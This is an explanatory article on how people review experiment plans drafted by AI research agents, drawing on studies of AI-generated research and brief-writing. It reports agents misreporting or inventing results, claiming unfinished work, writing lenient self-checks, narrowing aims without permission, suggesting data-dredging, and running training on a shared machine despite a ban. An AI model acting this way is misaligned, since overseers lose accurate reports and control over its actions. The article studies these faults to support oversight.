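# Human oversight of experiment plans drafted by AI research assistants

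## What an experiment plan contains and how AI systems draft one

Human oversight of experiment plans means that a person checks the research designs that AI systems draft, both before an experiment starts and while it runs. These AI systems, called research agents, are software built around a large language model. They draft research plans and may also write the code, run the experiments and report the results. The person, called the overseer, approves a plan, sends it back for changes or drops it. An experiment plan is a document that states the research question, what the experiment will compare and measure, and what anyone may conclude from it.

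Machines designed experiments before language models did. Adam, a "robot scientist" of 2009, made discoveries in yeast genetics and logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form so that people could audit each claim. Language-model agents take on a much wider range of questions but leave less of a record to audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems, most of them recent, and counts 15 that automate the design of experiments. The developers of 21 of the 24 disclose at least one point where a person is involved, though sometimes only to supply the topic. An overseer is there to supply scientific judgment, which means deciding whether an idea is new, whether a test is valid and whether the evidence is enough. The survey separates automating that judgment from automating research tasks.

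### The parts of a plan

In an invented example, a researcher asks an AI agent whether filtering low-quality dialogues out of the training data would lower a chatbot's rate of false statements. The agent proposes to train one model on all 100,000 dialogues and another on the 60,000 that pass a quality filter. It would then ask each model 200 questions and have an AI judge (another language model) mark the answers true or false. The agent expects filtering to reduce the rate of false statements from 20% (40 of 200 answers) to 15% (30 of 200). It plans to conclude that filtering makes language models more truthful.

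| Part | What it is for | First draft of the invented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Says what the experiment should find out, and so what lies outside it | Does filtering lower the chatbot's rate of false statements? |
| Comparison | Sets the conditions whose difference will answer the question | 60,000 filtered dialogues against all 100,000 |
| Measurement | Turns what happens into a number | An AI judge marks each answer true or false |
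| Sample | Sets how many observations there will be, and of what | 200 questions |
| Analysis | Says how to get from the numbers to a result | Compare the two rates; no statistical test named |
| Decision rule | Says in advance which results count for, against or as inconclusive | None |
| Budget | Limits computing, money and time, and divides them among the parts | None |
| Intended claim | States the conclusion the experiment should support | Filtering makes language models more truthful |

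*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a machine learning experiment plan into two levels. The upper level contains the main experiments, ablation studies (which remove one component of a method at a time to see what it contributes) and supplementary analyses, such as tests of how sensitive a result is to the settings. The lower level contains the choice of datasets, metrics and baselines (the existing methods a new one is compared with). A weak design causes problems later. Without the right ablation, researchers can't tell which component was responsible for a result, and a badly chosen baseline makes the comparison misleading even if the code is flawless.

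The analysis and the decision rule need more detail than a first draft usually suggests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies in which language models are the subjects. Researchers using it specify the main outcome, the statistical test, and the significance threshold or smallest effect that will count. They also state how they will handle malformed answers and refusals, because the choice between excluding them, retrying them and counting them as a separate category can change the result. If an AI judge does the scoring, they must include its exact prompt and version. The filtering plan has none of these details, so its agent could decide after the run whether "I don't know" counts as a false statement.

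The computing budget in an experiment plan affects what evidence the experiment produces. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that found a helpful activation function (a small component of a neural network) in the first hour and then often spent the rest of the run tuning random seeds and learning rates around it. The paper also reports that expensive processors sat idle for much of the time. If a plan reserves computing for the main comparison, the overseer can check such a run against that allocation.

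Of the eight parts of a plan, the intended claim is the one researchers are least used to writing down before an experiment. Including it lets an overseer compare the claim with the design while both can still change. All eight parts may be present but fit together badly, which is presumably why Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, grade machine-written plans against seven general guidelines as well as requirements specific to each goal. The guidelines include a well-justified rationale, efficient use of cost and effort, and consistency with the overall plan.

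### How the draft comes about

Typically, the researcher makes a request, and the agent searches the literature, proposes a design and asks about anything the request left open. It may also suggest extensions, such as another dataset or a second metric. Once the researcher agrees, the agent writes the code and starts the run. The order of these steps varies, as does how much the researcher supplies at the start. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) opens with the example of an economist studying the minimum wage who puts some datasets in a folder and launches an agent. The economist might name the exact statistical method and attach files describing the design, or just ask the agent to "find me something interesting".

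In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe a more disciplined version that they use in their own mathematics and machine learning research. The researcher provides the question, the tools and data, and any earlier work, including approaches that failed. The agent asks about scope, constraints and evaluation metrics, reads the files, and writes project instructions that it rereads at the start of every session. It then drafts a plan, which the researcher approves or refines. Once the plan is approved, the agent repeatedly explores, plans, implements, evaluates, analyses and records, in one case for over twenty hours without human intervention. Because the agent keeps refining and expanding the plan during this loop, the initial approval covers an outline, and the agent fills in much of the detail afterwards.

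In *Vibe physics* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes using such a plan for a difficult calculation in particle physics. He asked three language models for a plan. The models merged their proposals, and one of them, Claude, broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages, beginning with reviews of earlier papers. Schwartz let Claude edit the plan as it learned. Because he was watching, he also caught two departures from the plan that he had not asked for. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and it later tried to merge two tasks into one.

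In other systems, the dialogue is mostly between models. In the physics laboratory described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one model generates proposals, another reviews them as principal investigator, and others run the computations, operate the instruments and manage the work. For one investigation, people assembled the apparatus, told the models what it could do, and configured a safety agent with limits on voltage and power. Because the models' dialogue can continue without a human overseer, the overseer has to choose at which points to join it.

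Even a careful written plan leaves much undecided. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. The interviewees' plans constrained the overall task but left open which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities. One interviewee discovered by accident that the agent had set the sample size to 20 when the design needed 2,000. Checking has to continue after the work begins because agents can make errors like this one, though twelve interviews are too few to establish how common such errors are.

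### How far the practice has gone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning an AI that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, even when the work would occupy an experienced person for several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents' total running time was still lower than the total time people worked. The ratio doesn't measure output, because one researcher may run several agents at once and an hour of an agent's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a person's.

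High-level planning was "a minimal fraction of agent output tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) when OpenAI sorted the text and code its agents produced by research task. The list of tasks came from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

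A count of tokens can understate how much agents influence the outcome of experiments, because plans are much shorter than code. A one-page design can commit a week of computing but add few tokens. The design of a single experiment may also fall outside "high-level planning".

Over the preceding six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure covers every kind of intervention, so it is unclear how many corrected a design and how many repaired code.

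### Why check before the run

One reason, which Goel and colleagues point out, is that testing a plan by carrying it out is slow and expensive, and in medicine no adequate simulator exists. Academic advisers have long dealt with this by criticising students' plans before any experiment begins. Another reason is that an early mistake can affect everything after it. In the calculation that Schwartz supervised, the central formula was wrong because the model had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was the problem, although correcting it took only one short instruction.

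Cost is a weaker argument for settling the design first when runs are cheap, as many now are. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts a complete data analysis by an agent at about 15 minutes and $1.68. A stronger argument is that running the experiment first leaves more room for what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many choices about data collection, exclusions, outcomes and statistical models that a study leaves open. Once someone has seen the data, those choices can drift towards a wanted result. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in 2011 that undisclosed choices of this kind can badly inflate the rate of false positives, which are findings of an effect where none exists.

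Suppose the data contain no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. A researcher who tries *k* independent analyses then has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of finding at least one false effect, or about 40% for ten analyses and 64% for twenty. Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the true chance will usually be lower, but it still rises with each attempt.

Miao and colleagues gave agents one of two opposing beliefs about a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but had diverged by the last, and choosing which model to report widened the gap. The agents reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers had shuffled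 the immigration data to destroy any real relationship. Someone who reads only the finished report would find little to object to, since 137 of the 160 reported analyses across four questions passed review by another AI system, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

Fixing in advance the quantity that the agents had to estimate did not help much, as similar gaps remained. A plan that names its outcome but leaves the exclusions, control variables and model open therefore rules out only some of the possible analyses.

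The choice of AI model and the wording of prompts can also affect an experiment's results. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to follow a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse.

Miao and colleagues planted the bias themselves, but ordinary users bring their own. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. The paper does not report how many sessions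 went this way. It recommends letting users explore the data freely when debugging, but basing launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began. Preregistration, which means recording a time-stamped plan before anyone can know the results, applies the same principle to research in general.

### Four faults to look for

An overseer can check a draft for four faults in particular, all of them concerning honest errors rather than deliberate concealment by a model.

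Scope sprawl is the growth of a plan beyond what its question needs, usually through additions that each look reasonable. Suppose a researcher asks whether a lower learning rate makes training more stable, which takes two training runs. The agent suggests adding a second optimiser, and then testing three model sizes. Covering every combination now takes twelve runs.

A confound is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the one being tested, that could produce the result. Zimmer and colleagues found that when one change had worked, their agent tended to carry it into the next experiment together with a new idea, so nobody could tell which of the two had caused an improvement. People also change two things at once. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers 325 published experiments on AI coding tools, and in 115 of them at least one comparison changed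 both the language model and its harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. That is harmless if the claim is about the model and harness together, but an improvement in such a comparison can't be attributed to the harness alone.

Plans sometimes depend on unjustified assumptions, which are statements they give no adequate evidence for. These can be hard to spot because they tend to read like background knowledge. In the draft that Schwartz was checking, Claude had asserted, without deriving it, that a measure of the shape of particle debris grows in direct proportion to the energy of faint additional radiation. When Schwartz asked for the calculation from scratch, the relationship turned out to be quadratic.

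An inflated claim is a conclusion broader, stronger or more novel than the experiment's design could support. *Automating ML for Science* gives an example of inflated novelty in which the agent Claude Code, across several runs, treated cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough. These schedules, which use a cosine curve to shrink the size of a model's training steps, have been standard practice for years.

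## What reviews of AI-drafted research have found

The examples so far show that these faults occur, but an overseer also needs to know which to expect. The best evidence comes from studies in which experts graded AI-drafted research. In the earliest studies, the experts read proposals. In later ones, people carried out the proposals before the experts graded them, and the grades were very different.

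### Ideas judged on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An AI agent using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, all about prompting (ways of instructing a language model). Every proposal followed the same template, which included a step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote them all in a uniform style to keep the prose from revealing the source. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews.

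The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The experts may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

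For an overseer, the reviewers' comments are more useful than their scores. Their complaints about AI ideas fell into seven groups: vague details, misused datasets, missing or unsuitable baselines, unrealistic assumptions, excessive resource demands, weak motivation and neglect of established practice. One proposal treated plain statements as a question-answering dataset. Another assumed that a model can accurately flag its own false statements. A third involved retraining a 176-billion-parameter model, although the agent's prompt included an instruction to consider feasibility.

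Reviewers who complain about baselines often point to a confound. In one case, the AI had proposed that a model write down facts about a question and score them before answering. A reviewer wanted a comparison with a model that thinks of some facts first but doesn't score them, because any improvement might come entirely from the extra thinking.

### The same ideas after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas would score as well after researchers carried them out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from the first study, without revealing whether a human or an AI had written it. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each submitted code and a short paper. Fifty-eight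 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

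The two groups' scores diverged most on excitement and effectiveness, by about 1.8 points each. The effectiveness score before execution was a prediction, and for the AI ideas it was nearly two points too high.

Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on all four measures, but the study can't establish that they were better. If every review counts as a separate observation, the human lead is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. However, the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how that project turned out, so they are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. Counting each idea once leaves 19 human projects and 24 AI projects. Ideas vary a great deal in quality, so in a sample this small, a lead of 0.56 points in the overall score could well be chance (p = 0.175, where the usual threshold for significance is 0.05).

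Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of that variation, which is why the AI ideas' larger fall was significant on every measure. Chance may still have exaggerated the difference. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had started with an average expected-effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas they carried out had started at 4.83, compared with about 5.1 for all 49 human ideas. If these gaps arose from which reviewers happened to score which ideas, later scores would tend to move back toward the averages. That could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls in effectiveness, leaving roughly one point unexplained.

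The changes that researchers made while carrying out the projects explain little of the rest. They made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas, though they changed metrics more often in the AI projects (13 changes across 24 projects) than in the human ones (5 across 19). For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited reviewers largely because native speakers of several languages would rate the model's answers. After the project was carried out, a reviewer criticised it for having no human evaluation. Leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions.

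The reviewers' focus changed more. When reading proposals, they had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they discussed performance for nearly every project and noticed missing baselines and ablations, high computing costs and findings that might not generalise, most of which they had overlooked before. One AI project used metrics that did not match those of earlier work, and another made comparisons only with the simplest baselines. An overseer can often catch faults like these in the plan by reading the metrics and baselines line by line.

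Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and all the ideas concerned prompting, so these scores do not measure what current agents can do. Some newer work also replaces the people who carry out the experiments. According to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), a later system by Si and others automatically tests AI-generated ideas for training language models, and a search guided by the results can outperform the baselines. This works only for experiments that a computer can run and score.

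### Two whole projects, graded by people who knew the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on complete projects. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's attempt. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

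The two research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by altering the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model usage, additional money for graphics processors and full access to the web.

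The graders rejected both attempts, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". Both graders thought well of the literature reviews, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The engineering also went well. The agents debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to repair only one software fault. The attempts failed because of the experiment designs and how the agents responded when a design gave disappointing results.

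Both agents gave up reasonable hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had generated or picked by hand. Such tests have low statistical power, meaning they are unlikely to detect a real effect of a given size. The invented filtering plan has the same problem. If filtering lowered the rate of false statements from 20% to 15%, a standard test on 200 answers from each model, treated as independent samples, would detect the improvement only about one time in four, so an agent that dropped the idea after a null result would usually drop it even though it works.

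In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model. None beat simpler methods, and the agent concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "a huge leap". The claim is inflated even though it is negative, and an overseer might accept it because negative results sound modest.

The small tests did more damage because the agents committed early. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in trial runs, so they told these agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI agent judged that they had explored enough. The personality agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course in the 110 hours left before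 the original deadline. Because the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, rejecting each one too quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds of revision their own review tool never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made, such as the hand-picked examples. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Africa called the personality paper "dense and heavily hedged". Added caveats can make a claim honest without fixing a test that was too small to answer the question. Neither agent went back to design a better test, though each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

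The agents also lost track of their instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. Over a long run, the software has to compress earlier material to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once, and rules that an agent acknowledged on the first day may have no effect by the fourth. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Each agent had a prepaid credit for the best available review tool, but one never used it.

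There was little sign of deception. In five cases in the logs, a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. The agents tended to start with marketable claims and abandon them when the evidence contradicted them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have favoured their own approach. They are also co-authors of the evaluation, and its core team disclosed that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. A bug in the harness restarted the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, with some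 loss of memory each time.

To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it finally scaled one up. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper had no novel contribution. However, it did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The repeat makes it less likely that one model or harness caused the failures, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

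### Plans and ideas compared with published research

Larger studies compare models' proposals with published research instead of using expert graders. Liu and colleagues gave seven models the task, related work and method from each of 300 machine learning papers and asked them to design the experiments. An AI judge compared each design with the one in the paper, awarding up to five points for each of six parts. The average total was 14.81 out of 30, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.62.

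The models were better at deciding which kinds of experiment to run than at choosing datasets, baselines and metrics. No model averaged above 3 for any of those three choices, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.01 for datasets compared with 4.62 for supplementary analyses. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. Most papers need a main experiment and some ablations, but several datasets may serve equally well, and a model loses marks for picking a good alternative to the original. However, human reviewers complained about the same choices in both Si studies and in the shadow evaluations, so the weakness is unlikely to be only an artefact of the judge.

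Giving the models web search did not help. Five of the seven showed no significant change, while GPT-5.2 fell from 18.22 to 16.77 points. Splitting the work into stages raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.47. In Liu and colleagues' staged workflow, a model first selects datasets and baselines, recording a reason for each choice, and only then designs the experiments. Even then, GPT-5.2 earned 12.43 of the 15 points for planning but only 8.04 of the 15 for datasets, baselines and metrics.

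Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, examined the kinds of research ideas that models produce. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and had each model propose an idea. Another model classified the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

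Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% across the nine models. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing approaches made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of their one-sentence summaries and 2% of the human ones. Human ideas more often replaced one component or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had mixed together.

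This matters for experiment plans because combinations are harder to test. If a new method combines two existing ones, the plan must test the combined method, each part alone and a baseline to show where an improvement came from. Replacing one component may need only one comparison. An agent that favours combinations will therefore tend to propose larger plans, with more chances to leave out a condition needed to isolate the cause.

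The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because their ideas were first attempts, while the human ideas came from published papers and had survived months of work and peer review. Some of the narrower human ideas may have started out as grand syntheses. But more computing did not bring the models closer to the human pattern. When Chen and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in two models, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one and from 52.2% to 59.1% in the other. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not help either. The individual ideas were not always poor. The automatic classifier rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals slightly more specific than the human ones, yet at least 47% of every model's ideas followed the connecting pattern. An overseer who sees one polished plan at a time would have trouble noticing that pattern.

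### Which faults persist in newer models

The most recent test found that stronger models have begun to avoid some faults but still share others with weaker models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good study would have to meet. Nine agents each received 15 of these assignments, with the conditions stated in full and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

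The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it failed any one item. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, passed 84% of the items about the research and 98% of those about integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. The table gives the number of each model's 15 papers in which the judge found a fault.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
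| Paper and code do not match | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Numbers contradict the records | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claims work that was not done | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test data used during development | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Misses a condition the scientist set | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

False reporting has clearly become rarer in the newer models, though the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which may be lenient towards its own work. Lee and colleagues' figures for Opus 4.8 look much worse than the few misreports that Kirgis and colleagues found with the same model. This may be because Kirgis and colleagues told their main agent to check its subordinates, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between paper and code, including careless ones.

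Lenient self-checking has been more persistent. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs, drawn from all nine agents, and found it in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but took the list of expected experiments from the faulty schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 complete and missed the four unscheduled experiments, which only a comparison with the original plan would have revealed.

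In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on, often documenting the shortfall instead of fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same habit when their agents answered criticism with caveats. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. It identifies 45 failure patterns in 800 runs on 100 tasks, and traces most of them to agents not checking their output against their findings and not questioning the approach they had taken. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. Fei and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the models, but their design can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because no model ran in more than one harness.

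AI proposals tend to be too ambitious, requiring, for example, panels of native speakers or the retraining of an enormous model. When agents run the experiments, however, they often do less than planned. In 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent ran fewer experiments, used an easier comparison or narrowed the aim without permission. An overseer may therefore receive results from a less ambitious study than the one they approved.

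It is less clear whether ideas or execution will remain the weaker part. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI and human papers in economics and found a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. Kirgis and colleagues' graders, by contrast, found the first hypotheses reasonable and objected to what followed. The two studies differ in field, grading and starting point. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations received a good question from the people who had thought of it. An overseer who supplies the question may therefore avoid some of the weakness in ideas, but will still have to check the design.

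### Why a plan's appeal predicts results poorly

In the execution study, an idea's scores on paper were mostly only weakly related to its scores after someone had carried it out. AI ideas rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out.

Part of the explanation is what reviewers reward. In the 2024 study, an idea's overall score correlated strongly with its scores for excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and novelty (0.73), but barely with its score for feasibility (0.10). Several reviewers said their scores assumed the experiments would succeed. Language models seem to have a similar bias. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a study called HindSight, which found that ideas a language model rated more novel were less likely to match later research.

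Reviewers' scores for written ideas are also noisy. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on placing it among the best or the worst. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 66% on the same measure for full papers at NeurIPS in 2021. One reader's enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that a plan is good. Scores this inconsistent can't predict much, so the weak relationship doesn't prove that good and bad plans are impossible to tell apart.

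Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse. The agent in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. When the ranking is imperfect, some of the top ideas will look better than they are, and such ideas become more common at the top as the pool grows. An overseer who asks an agent for twenty plans and approves the most attractive one runs the same risk.

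## Writing the brief and keeping the plan within its scope

The brief contains the overseer's written instructions, including the requirements for the plan, and the agent receives it before drafting anything. Unless those requirements are written down beforehand, an overseer who asks for twenty plans and picks the best has little to judge them by. The brief also makes scope sprawl easier to spot, because it records the question the plan was meant to answer.

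### What to write before the agent drafts

A brief should contain one question, the decision that the answer will serve, a decision rule, fixed constraints, a budget, exclusions and conditions for stopping. In the invented filtering example, the researcher gave the agent only the question. A fuller brief might look like this:

| Part of the brief | What the researcher might write |
|---|---|
| Question | Does quality filtering lower this chatbot's rate of false statements? |
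| Decision | Whether to filter the training data for the chatbot's next release |
| Decision rule | Adopt filtering if the rate falls by at least 3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Drop it if the whole interval lies below a 3-point fall. Treat anything else as inconclusive. |
| Fixed constraints | The base model, the filter and the AI judge stay as they are |
| Budget | $2,000 of computing, at least half of it for the main comparison, and up to 2,000 test questions per model |
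| Exclusions | No other model sizes, languages or filters. Ideas for these go on a separate list. |
| Stopping | Stop and ask if the judge disagrees with a person on more than 5 of 50 trial answers, or if half the money is gone before the main comparison starts |

The decision named in the brief determines how precise and how general the answer must be. A team deciding about one release needs to know whether filtering helps its chatbot enough to justify the cost. It does not yet need a result about language models in general, and an agent that knows what the team is deciding has less reason to propose an experiment to get one.

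A decision rule needs a minimum effect as well as a direction. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an agent redesign an image classifier through about 100 successive experiments. The agent was to keep any change that beat the best accuracy so far, with no minimum gain. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it kept one change that gained 0.01 percentage points and discarded a later one that gained the same amount. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each gain was one more correctly classified image. Retraining the same network with a different random seed would usually change the score by more than that.

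Constraints have to be worded to rule out partial compliance. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. Some models produced text committing to the goal but followed it only partly. When the prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from frequent lapses to consistent compliance. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all, so clearer wording prevents only some lapses.

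There is some evidence that agents rely on explicit exclusions even when the task is clear. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test of coding agents on 500 harmless tasks. Removing an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent seems to have relied on that statement instead of inferring the limits from the task. The effect may be larger or smaller when an agent drafts a plan, but an exclusion takes only a sentence to write.

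### A brief in use

Safdar and Saadeldin's project ran for about ten weeks and used roughly 2,400 GPU hours. They asked whether an image classifier can perform well by relating its internal feature channels to one another, without the standard mechanism for relating different parts of an image. They chose this unusual constraint partly so that the agent could not fall back on published recipes.

Safdar and Saadeldin's brief stated the question, the constraint, the dataset, limits on the network's size and computation, and the measure of success (accuracy on a fixed set of held-out images). A separate workflow template required the agent to run one experiment at a time, change one variable in each, and log it in seven fields: title, motivation, basis in the literature, exact change, budget, result and status. The agent filled in the first five before submitting the job, so each entry was a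 small experiment plan, with its reasons recorded before the result came in. They report that the agent's decisions got worse when they briefly dropped the template to save text.

Partway through, they added a rule that every hypothesis must either cite a specific earlier result or be labeled as the agent's own extrapolation. Before the rule, 2 of 42 hypotheses changed the network's code, and the rest only adjusted settings. Afterwards, 16 of 21 changed code. The increase can't be credited to the rule alone, because the agent gained access to research papers and permission to edit code at the same time. The rule is still useful to an overseer, because the label shows which parts of a plan rest on the agent's guesswork.

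The agent did not follow everything in these documents. It never tried some directions the brief suggested, such as checking how much results vary with the random seed, and tended to keep working near its latest success. An overseer who needs a particular check should make it a requirement. The agent also tried to run training on a shared login computer despite an explicit ban, and the team had to install a script to block such runs.

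The agent also did not recognise when it had run out of useful ideas. The last 29 experiments of the first phase produced only six gains, averaging 0.17 points. In the final phase, the agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on the same design. People had to end both phases. A numerical stopping condition, such as ten experiments in a row without a gain above the minimum, would probably work better than an instruction to stop when progress slows.

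Some of the agent's early findings later became bad constraints. Mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it with a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. The agent carried its old settings over and retested them only after the team amended the brief. If a brief fixes a setting because of an earlier result, it should state the conditions under which that result held. This evidence comes from a single run of one agent, with no second workflow for comparison.

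### How tight a brief should be

Researchers at Anthropic have tried looser and tighter instructions on the same problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

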